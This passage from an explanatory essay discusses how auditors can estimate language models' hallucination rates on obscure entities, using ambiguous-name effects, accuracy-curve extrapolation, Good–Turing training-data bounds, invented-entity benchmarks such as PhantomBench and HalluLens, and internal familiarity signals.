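A model can also lose marks because the question could refer to more than one person. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a much less famous musician. If an auditor asks when Abe Lincoln was born and means the musician, a model that gives the president's date of birth will be marked wrong, even though it answered a reasonable reading of the question.

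This happens often enough to affect published results. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8% to 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar benchmarks concern entities whose names are not unique. Making the questions specific improved accuracy by up to 24.7%, with larger gains for models that retrieved documents than for models working from memory.

Ambiguous names probably make accuracy seem to fall more steeply with rarity than it does, because when two people share a name, a model is more likely to assume that the question is about the famous one. Suppose a model answers 60% of clear questions about rare entities correctly, but 20% of the test questions are ambiguous and it gets all of those wrong by choosing the wrong person. Its measured accuracy will be 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, which is 12 points lower because of how the questions were worded.

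An added detail doesn't always prevent the mistake. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, "published in 1996". The answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. This was a real error because the title and year were enough to identify the book. An auditor should also keep some ambiguous questions if people actually ask that way. Someone who types only the deputy mayor's name and gets the surveyor's year of birth has received a false answer about the deputy mayor. It makes sense to report results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately.

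### A test in which rarity hardly mattered

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no connection between rarity and hallucination. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries and asked for each highlighted term's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. The models hallucinated codes only slightly more often for rarer concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of hallucinated codes was −0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

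This is consistent with the accuracy curves, because Born and colleagues counted a code as hallucinated only if it did not exist in the current US edition of the catalogue. GPT-5.2 gave a nonexistent code 14% of the time and the correct code 30% of the time. The other 56% were real codes for the wrong disease, which did not count as hallucinations, so the correlation did not cover most of its errors.

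Born and colleagues also measured frequency indirectly, by counting concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. A condition that is common in hospital notes may have a code that rarely appears online. They describe correlating hallucination rates with raw frequencies rather than their logarithms, in which case a few very common concepts could have strongly influenced the result. They also work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and used its software both to estimate the frequencies and to relabel the test data.

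*Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) shows a strong effect of rarity in a similar task where the researchers knew the training frequencies. They trained a small model to assign diagnosis codes to hospital records and scored it on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing codes. The standard version scored 61 out of 100 for codes that appeared more than 500 times in its training set, 16 for those that appeared 11 to 50 times, and under 4 for those that appeared ten times or fewer. Accuracy may fall steeply while the rate of one kind of error, such as inventing a code, stays nearly flat, so an auditor should not assume that every kind of mistake becomes more common with rarity.

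### Extending the curve

Even a careful accuracy curve may support very different estimates outside the range of the data. Suppose an auditor scores politicians by how many web pages name them, then measures a model's error rate on four groups, with the model attempting every question. The least popular group averages about 1,000 pages per person. The auditor then fits two simple curves to the results. Each time the number of pages falls by a factor of ten, the first curve adds 5.5 percentage points to the error rate, and the second multiplies it by 1.5.

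| Web pages per person | Measured error rate | Adding 5.5 points | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 16.4% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| 1,000 | 23.1% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| 100 | no data | 28.0% | 35.4% |
| 10 | no data | 33.5% | 53.2% |
| 1 | no data | 39.0% | 79.7% |

Both curves stay within about 0.6 points of every measurement. With 400 politicians in each group, the margin of error is between 2 and 4 points, so the data don't favor either curve. But their predicted error rates for a deputy mayor who appears on a single page are 39% and 80%. Reducing the margin to 0.6 points in the third group would take nearly 15,000 politicians, and even then another curve might fit just as well and predict a different rate.

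Neither formula can hold indefinitely. One more step would take the second past 100%, and the first gives a negative error rate for people slightly more famous than those in the top group. A curve that levels off near 0% and 100% avoids impossible values, but the auditor still has to guess where it bends. The real curve may level off early for facts that a model can guess, as with countries in PopQA. If the model begins to abstain, its error rate over all questions may start to fall, as GPT-4's did.

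Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated accuracy by model size rather than by popularity. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Extending it, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on those questions, over 600,000 times as many as the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in Li's test. Yet by 2026 Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking, could recall about four fifths of the facts from WikiProfile's rare pages. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the questions are different and the estimate was about BLOOM, but it suggests that a close fit within one family of models is a poor guide to what later training methods can achieve.

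Measuring accuracy on rarer entities would reduce the need to extrapolate, but asking a language model to write the extra questions does not work well. When Li had GPT-5 generate questions at specified levels of difficulty, about 82% fell in the two easiest of the seven tiers, regardless of the level requested. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata and from databases of researchers, which have verified answers. But an entity has to be fairly well documented to appear in such a database with the relevant fact filled in.

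### Obscure people with known answers

An obscure person whose birth year is on record is usually better documented than an equally obscure person whose birth year isn't. The auditor can test the model only on the person with a recorded birth year, and the page that supplied the answer may have been in the model's training data. The curve of accuracy against popularity can therefore be wrong even at popularity levels with plenty of measurements.

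Suppose 100 local officials each appear on ten web pages, and for 30 of them, one of those pages gives a year of birth. A model is asked for all 100 birth years and answers every time. It gets 9 of the 30 wrong (30%). No page gives the year for the other 70, so the model has to guess, and it gets 63 of them wrong (90%). The auditor can check only the 30 and so reports an error rate of 30%, but the true rate for all 100 is 72%.

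Abstentions can reverse the direction of the bias. If the model abstains for 60 of the 70 undocumented officials and guesses wrongly for the other ten, it makes 19 mistakes in total. Its error rate is then 19% over all questions, lower than the 30% in the auditor's test, but 48% over the 40 questions it attempted. The auditor can count the abstentions without an answer key, but cannot tell how many of the ten guesses were wrong.

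The published curves all have this gap. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they thought a count of zero was probably a software error. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it also removed any question whose answer really was missing from the training text. Mallen and colleagues could ask only about facts recorded in Wikidata. Calderon and colleagues started from Wikipedia articles and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed a check against web search, so even their rare facts are documented online.

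A larger test from the same sources won't bring the estimate closer to the true rate. If the auditor found 3,000 more officials with published birth years, the estimate would be more precise but still around 30%, while the true rate would still be 72%.

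## Can counts from the training data predict the error rate?

An accuracy curve needs entities with known answers, which tend to be the better documented ones. Counting facts in the training data avoids this problem because the auditor doesn't have to look up any answers. If an auditor could see the training data, the number of facts that appear in it only once would indicate how many are missing from it, and so how often the model has to guess.

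### Estimating what a sample has missed

The statistical tool for this is Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be new from the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 statements of people's birthdays from newspapers, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once in the collection. The method estimates that about 20% (2,000 ÷ 10,000) of the next birthdays newspapers print will be missing from the collection.

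This works because the next statement to arrive should be about as likely to be new as a statement removed at random from the 10,000. The removed statement's birthday would be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the 2,000 that appear once, which has a 20% chance.

The estimate divides by the number of statements rather than the number of people. If the other 8,000 statements are about 500 celebrities, with 16 statements each, the collection covers 2,500 people and 80% of them appear once. The estimate is still 20%, because celebrities will take up most of the next batch of statements too. A model may remember all 2,000 of the birthdays that appear once. They are used only to estimate how many birthdays the collection lacks.

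### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound on how often a model writes something false. They assume that the training data has no errors and that each document contains at most one fact. For a model trained on n documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false share ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n

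- The false share is the share of the model's output that is false when it writes without a prompt.
- The once-seen share is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear in exactly one document divided by n.
- Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of statements in the kind of text it learned from.
- Facts ÷ falsehoods compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones of the same kind.
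- The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. It is 7 percentage points for 10,000 documents and 0.7 points for a million.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability, such as one in a million, each make up that same fraction of what people write, on average.

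Calibration leads a model to state falsehoods about facts missing from its training data. Suppose 20% of the birthdays that newspapers print next are missing from that data. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its output to birthdays it hasn't seen, because otherwise it would assign almost no probability to a fifth of the birthdays in future text. But the data doesn't show which unseen birthdays are true. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to wrong dates.

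A model could avoid this by only repeating its training documents or by always abstaining, but either would make it poor at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If a model gave a large group of statements too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions. Training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained model should have few of these errors left.

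The same paper extends the theorem to questions and abstentions, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This is an approximation for very large samples. Under the 2023 formula, the ratio of one correct birthday to 364 wrong ones is enough to remove the guarantee, because it subtracts 82 percentage points. The 2025 formula subtracts only about half a point for the ratio but more for sample size. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is zero with 10,000 examples, about 8% with a million, and about 18% with 100 million.

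Even then, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated program, with no practical use, whose rate of false statements never exceeds that share, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum that holds for calibrated models in general. Real models also reproduce errors from their training data and fail to retain some of the facts in it, so their error rates can be far higher.

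The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, meaning facts like a person's birthday that nobody could work out from other facts. It doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model that has learned the rule can get right without having seen them. Facts about local officials are often somewhere in between. In a town where one party wins every seat, a model can guess a councillor's party, so the once-seen share would overstate how likely the guess is to be wrong.

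Some arbitrary facts, such as the titles of academic papers, rarely appear only once in the training data, because authors, universities and indexes all repeat them. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and that models may do it because of their limited capacity. They suggest that the notes of public meetings, by contrast, contain many facts that appear nowhere else.

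### Tests with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on data they could control. They started with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often they repeated records, they varied the once-seen share from 0% to 100%. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and they counted any record that didn't match a real one as false.

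The false share rose in a roughly straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem predicts this direction, and the shallower slope doesn't contradict it, because the formula subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the once-seen share. But an auditor who couldn't measure miscalibration and used the once-seen share as the minimum error rate would have set that minimum at about twice the actual error rate.

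Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies, varying the share that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again produced fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. In a sample where about 28% appeared only once, the researchers also deliberately disturbed calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. The smallest T5 model's share of false statements fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, but early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

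The same sample can therefore lead to quite different error rates, depending on the model and the training schedule. Miao and Kearns considered using the bound as an equation to predict the rate, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets. They instead treat it as a guide to the direction of the effect.

The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, because chemistry makes some untested materials more plausible than others. In this version, a model that generates statements outside its training data produces discoveries as well as falsehoods. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every false claim.

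The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. They set the once-seen share at eleven levels from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 examples at each level in the first stage of training. In a parallel task with 20,000 examples, the models proposed single edits to DNA sequences.

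In both tasks, the models found more of the correct answers as the once-seen share rose. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also counted false proposals, using unseen materials from the 2024 copy, and these rose too. When they trained the model on the same materials three or five times instead of once, calibration error rose with the once-seen share, but discoveries no longer did.

For facts with some underlying pattern, a high once-seen share suggests that a model will often go beyond what it has read, but does not indicate how often it will be wrong when it does. The share also depended on how the researchers defined "seen once". They counted a material as seen once if no other example had the same combination of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as repeats of each other. For DNA, they counted a sequence of 200 letters as seen once if it shared no more than 150 with any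 other.

### What an auditor would need

Outside auditors seldom have a model's training data. They could count facts in a smaller public collection of text instead, but this is a poor substitute because a fact that occurs once in a tenth of the training data may occur ten times in all of it.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove the need to measure miscalibration, which depends on the unknown frequencies of statements in the wider world. They instead use the "innovation rate", the share of a model's output that is absent from its training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's other main assumptions, most of this new output is probably false, whether or not the model is calibrated. In a small test of simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the share of output that failed to pass as a review closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can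 pass as a review without being true, so the test is weak evidence about facts. Measuring the innovation rate still requires the training data.

An auditor who does have the data must decide what counts as the same fact. In the earlier example of 10,000 birthday statements, suppose that 600 of the 2,000 apparent one-offs are really 300 birthdays that newspapers worded in two different ways. Merging them lowers the once-seen share from 20% to 14%. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the other birthdays appear three times each only because two websites copied the original article. The theorem assumes independent documents, so the auditor should arguably drop the copies. Dropping them leaves 8,000 statements, including 3,000 one-offs, and raises the share to 37.5%. Developers often remove duplicates before training, so the share may also depend on whether the auditor counts before or after that step.

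The estimate also covers different questions from those an auditor of rare entities would ask. The original theorem is about what a model writes unprompted. The 2025 version covers questions, but assumes that people ask about each subject as often as it comes up in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. Famous people therefore dominate the average. Good–Turing estimation also ignores facts that nobody ever writes down, because they can't appear in future text. The missing birth years of the 70 officials in the earlier example add nothing to the estimate, even though a model asked for them has to guess or abstain.

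For a chatbot, the largest problem is that developers train the model further after pretraining, to follow instructions and often to abstain when unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a badly calibrated program that never makes a false statement, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

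Training after pretraining disturbs calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while models with further training were often overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction training. On average, that training and the chat format together raised a standard measure of calibration error by 15.8%. Both studies measure confidence in answers, which differs from the theorem's miscalibration term, so an auditor can't simply subtract their figures from the once-seen share.

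A miscalibrated model isn't necessarily more accurate, either. If the once-seen share is 20% and miscalibration is 25 points, the floor on the error rate is below zero, which any model satisfies. The model could be cautious and abstain whenever it is unsure, or overconfident and wrong half the time.

The counts are most useful to a developer, who has both the training data and the pretrained model. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound holds separately for different kinds of facts, so the developer could compare once-seen shares for, say, officials' birth years, former jobs and council votes. If the shares were 40%, 15% and 60%, the pretrained model would probably invent council votes most often, and the developer would know this before checking any claims. The forecast would also cover facts an outside auditor couldn't find a source for, as long as somebody had written them down somewhere.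 The developer could then focus abstention training and checks of the finished chatbot on council votes.

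## Do invented entities show how a model treats real but obscure ones?

Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data, but they can ask the model about things that don't exist. Suppose an auditor makes up a deputy mayor, with a plausible name and a real town, and asks when she took office. Any date in the reply is a fabrication, so the auditor only has to check whether the model gave a date or abstained, which is much easier than checking whether a date is correct.

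Testing a model on invented entities measures its error rate on questions about things that don't exist, which people do ask, for example when they misremember a name. Using that rate as a substitute for the error rate on real but obscure entities assumes that a model treats a real official it has no information about the same way it treats an invented one. Studies disagree on whether models do. Even where they do, the test only shows the auditor how often a model answers questions about obscure entities, and the share of those answers that are false remains unknown.

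### Making up names

An invented name has to look real, or a model may reject it for its spelling alone. One method is to recombine parts of real names, as Jung and Gonen (2026) did in *PHANTOMBENCH* to produce 62,411 invented concepts. For entities, they split the names of real events, places and creative works into phrases that recur in many names, such as "Battle for", and rarer, more specific words, such as "Wagner". A program then joined one of each to make names such as "Battle for Wagner". It produced 25,510 entities, including a "Dock Hill miners' strike" and a "Polish Amarante municipal election".

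The other 36,901 concepts are technical terms. The program made each one by replacing half of the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule".

An auditor can also invent names with a simple program that learns which letters tend to follow one another in real names. This avoids borrowing a real surname or place name. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses names with no obvious real parts, such as a city called Staakess and a drug called Alostat, to stand in for facts that a model can't have learned.

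Language models can write the names too. *HalluLens* uses them to invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often identify names they wrote themselves as fictional, which would give the model that wrote the test an advantage. The researchers therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles.

Even carefully invented names can differ from real ones in their spelling patterns. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, invented Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and matched their names to real ones in length. Given one real and one invented name, a program that looked only at short letter sequences could still tell them apart about 79% of the time. A model might therefore abstain because a name looks odd rather than because it has no information about the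 person. An auditor can run the same test on a list of invented names before using it, and replace the names that are easiest to spot.

### Checking that a name is free

How firmly an auditor can rule out a real match for an invented name depends on where the auditor looks. *HalluLens* checks recombined species names against a database of more than 145,000 species and other biological groups, and recombined medicine names against a list of about 250,000 medicines. The researchers searched the web for businesses and events, which have no such list. An auditor who invents councillors could rule out a real match more firmly with a full official register than with a web search.

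Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any invented name that appeared in it. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates (28%), so recombination often produces a phrase that somebody has already used. They then had a model with web search look up 2,260 of the surviving names, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Another check found that 156 of the 2,260 (6.9%) appear in Dolma in slightly different wording, though some of the variants mean something else.

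Neither problem changed the results much. When the researchers removed the flagged names and recalculated 64 rates, none changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Removing the names with variants changed none by more than 1.7 points.

An online search can't prove that an invented entity doesn't exist, because some real entities have never been put online. There may really have been a miners' strike at a place called Dock Hill, recorded only in an undigitised newspaper. But a model could not have read that newspaper either, so any details it gave about the strike would still be guesses.

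Inventing a person is harder than inventing a strike, because almost any combination of an ordinary first name and surname belongs to somebody. Jung and Gonen removed people from one of their sources to protect privacy and took the rest of their names from events and technical terms, so PhantomBench doesn't test invented people. An auditor who invents a deputy mayor should put the town and the office in the question. The auditor then only has to check that nobody of that name held that office.

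### Asking whether something exists, or assuming that it does

An auditor can ask "Is the Dock Hill miners' strike a real event?" or "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" The second question presupposes that the strike happened. Jung and Gonen asked whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. A judge then decided whether the model had abstained. Doubting the premise, asking for more context and openly answering about something else all counted as abstaining. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all questions on which the model didn't abstain.

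The study tested 23 models, all answering from memory. Six small open-weight models answered questions about the whole set, and the others about subsets of roughly 1,000 concepts. On average, the six models accepted 16.2% of the invented concepts as real when asked whether they existed, but gave explanations for 33.4% when asked what they meant. A model may therefore deny that something exists in one conversation and describe it in another.

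The effect was larger in some of the other models. These are the hallucination rates on invented entities, without the technical terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

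GPT-OSS looks like one of the safest models in the first column but is nearly the worst in the last. People who ask about a local strike usually want to know when or where it happened, so an auditor who tested only existence questions would greatly underestimate the rate in everyday use.

Larger models were not reliably less likely to answer questions about invented entities. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave a location for 16% of them, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so for 43%. Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma's rate was 47%, compared with 90% for the general model Jung and Gonen tested alongside it. On invented legal terms, the specialist model SaulLM had a rate of 90%, compared with 64% for the general model.

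Whether a model accepts an invented name also seems to depend on the kind of name. All 13 models in *HalluLens*, which date from 2024 or earlier, accepted recombined species and medicine names more often than model-written names of businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others. But the two groups also covered different subjects, so the way the names were made may not explain the gap. A low rate also doesn't always mean that a model recognised the fakes, because Gemma models declined questions about medicines whether or not the medicine was real.

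### Fabrication that the count misses

An abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found specific factual claims about related subjects in 23 of them. Eleven of the 23, or 17% of all 64, included something false or nonexistent. With only 64 responses, the true share of abstentions with such errors could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the event was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

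A model can also answer about a different entity without saying so. One model, asked about "deathinducing excitation", explained the "death-inducing signaling complex", which is real. Everything in such an answer may be true, but a user could easily miss the substitution.

Jung and Gonen estimated how often a model had merely corrected the spelling of a name to one that appears in Dolma. Counting all those responses as abstentions would lower the hallucination rate by only 0.45 points on average. They could not reliably count the responses that substituted a clearly different subject, because a search for those also returned many responses in which the model told the user about the change.

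### Evidence that models treat the two alike

Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts to test whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They called a concept rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common if it appeared at least 500 times. They asked eight models four kinds of question about terms and about entities, which gives 64 combinations of model, question and concept type. Across these combinations, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare concepts and 0.306 with those on common concepts.

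Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting that the user had made a typo, or asking for context. They scored how much the mix of types differed between two groups of concepts, from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). In the typical model, invented concepts differed from rare ones by 0.09 and from common ones by 0.43.

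This is good evidence that models which abstain more on invented concepts also abstain more on rare ones, but it doesn't show that they abstain equally often on both. Suppose a model abstains on 40%, 60% and 80% of invented entities for three kinds of question, and on 10%, 30% and 50% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, but for every kind of question the model is 30 percentage points less likely to abstain when the entity is real.

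The evidence is also narrow because the 64 combinations come from only eight models, seven small open-weight ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two people rated how specific the entities' names sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and the invented ones averaged 2.6, compared with 3.6 for the rare ones. "Delta Air train crash" sounds more like a description than a name, which might affect whether a model abstains. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also warn that researchers still need to check whether invented stand-ins capture how models represent facts they don't know.

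Web search would probably make chatbots treat invented entities and real but obscure ones less alike. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstain on invented concepts, likely because the search finds nothing. But a search for a real deputy mayor may find two election results and a page about someone else, which a chatbot could use to produce a wrong answer.

### An experiment that points the other way

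Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HALLUHARD* that models abstained on invented items but struggled with real, little-known ones. Most of the benchmark consists of long conversations that a judge checks against retrieved sources, but this finding comes from a separate set of 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Two groups covered real artworks by lesser-known artists and real research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and two covered invented artworks and papers. The other three asked about extremely obscure or made-up facts in history, geography and science.

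Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for real and invented items, asking, for example, who wrote a paper or in what year an artist made a work. The real items included *Surface 6* by Abir Karmakar, and the invented ones included *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by "Aisha K. Belmonte". In both art and research, models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented. The researchers call the gap pronounced, but show it in a chart without giving the percentages. With 50 questions in a group, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

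If this pattern is general, an auditor who relies on invented names will overestimate how well the model handles real ones. Several differences between the studies might explain why their results seem to conflict.

Question wording probably doesn't explain the gap that Fan and colleagues found. Every template in the art and research groups presupposes that the item exists. In PhantomBench, such questions made most models more likely to invent details, so they should have narrowed the gap.

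Stronger models may be better at detecting when they have no information at all. Fan and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2, which are more capable than most of the models used to calculate the 0.777 correlation. GPT-5.2 also abstained more often with "thinking" than without it, especially on little-known real items, although DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.6 Flash is newer than GPT-5.2 and still gave a location for 28% of PhantomBench's invented entities.

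The invented names may have been easier to spot. *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* reads like something a language model would write, and the models in *HalluLens* accepted far fewer model-written names than recombined ones. Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated more about names that looked more natural, though the correlations were only about 0.2. Running the same models on both sets of names would test this explanation.

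The studies may also disagree partly because they measured different things. A strong correlation can occur alongside a large gap in abstention, as the example with 30 points shows, so both findings could be true of the same model.

Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The model refused to answer about 24% of the well-known athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. It refused more often for obscure athletes than for invented ones, the reverse of what Fan and colleagues found. The 17-point difference could be due to chance in samples of this size, but the results give no sign that invented athletes triggered more refusals than obscure ones.

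Gemma's refusal rate also varied widely by subject. In a larger test with real entities at every level of popularity, the model refused 52% to 64% of the time for athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for cities. An auditor can't assume that a gap measured on artworks applies to officials, or that one model's gap applies to another.

### How a half-familiar name might prevent a refusal

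Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more prone to error on little-known items than on either invented or well-known ones. An invented painting is absent from the training data, so the model abstains. A real but obscure painting appears there just enough for the model to guess, but too little for the guess to be accurate.

Earlier research offers a possible mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested small Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for patterns of internal activity that separated the two groups, and found one that appeared almost only for known entities and another that appeared almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity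 pattern, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity pattern.

The researchers could change the model's behaviour by adjusting these patterns. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest model refuse almost every question, and in one example it refused to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. Across 100 questions about unknown entities, however, strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, while removing the "unknown" pattern reduced them much more.

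If refusal depends on whether a name seems familiar, recognising the name could be enough to prevent a refusal, even when the model lacks the requested fact. If the deputy mayor's name appeared in two lists of election results in the training data, the model might recognise it and then invent her year of birth. But Ferrando and colleagues left out entities that fell between "known" and "unknown", so they didn't test half-familiar names.

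Brzezinka did include obscure athletes in a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Shifting the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting it the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. This is strong evidence that an internal familiarity signal can control refusal in that model. The evidence is weaker for obscure athletes, who fall between the well-known and the invented. Without any intervention, the signal barely predicted which athletes the model would refuse to discuss within either the obscure group or the invented one.

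An internal signal that a name is unfamiliar also isn't enough to make a model abstain. In the larger test, Brzezinka included one model from each of three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. Their internal activity separated real entities from invented ones well, but none refused a question in 1,600 answers. Developers have to train a model to act on the signal, and how they do so may affect whether it answers questions about half-familiar names.

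### Why abstention rates don't give an error rate

If a model treated rare and invented entities exactly alike, an auditor could use invented ones to learn how often it answers questions about rare ones, but not how often it is right. Two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions about rare entities could still differ in how many they answer correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 400 | 400 |
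| Correct answers | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 570 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 50% | 95% |

The two models have the same abstention rate, so a comparison like Jung and Gonen's can't distinguish them. The second could have learned almost nothing about these entities and be more likely to guess.

Real models differ in the same way. *HalluLens* also asked short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet both declined 57% of them. Of the questions they answered, Llama got 27% wrong and Claude 56%. Accuracy can also vary widely within a single model. Bielik-11B never refused a question in Brzezinka's test, yet it answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of entities and 68% for the most-viewed tenth.

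The rate at which a model accepts invented names isn't a good substitute for its error rate either. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both accepted about 40% of the invented names in *HalluLens*, but 51% and 76% of their answers to the Wikipedia questions, respectively, were wrong. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.6. The test therefore gives some idea of which models make more mistakes, but not how many they make.

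An auditor could get an error rate by making two further assumptions. One is that the model always answers correctly when it knows the fact. The other is that when it doesn't know, it answers as often as it does for an invented entity, and is always wrong. Let *a* be the share of questions about invented entities that the model answers, and *A* the share of questions about rare ones. All the abstentions on rare entities then come from facts the model doesn't know, and for each of them there are *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) fabrications. So:

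false answers, as a share of all questions about rare entities = (1 − *A*) × *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

If the model answers 40% of questions about invented entities and 60% of questions about rare ones, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 27% of all questions about rare entities. That is 44% of the model's answers about them.

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption that the model treats unknown real entities like invented ones. Suppose half-familiar names make the model answer 55% of the time when it doesn't know the fact, instead of 40%. The estimated share of false answers then rises from 27% to 49% of all questions, and from 44% to 81% of the model's answers. The formula also counts every guess as false, although some will be right, such as a nationality inferred from a surname.

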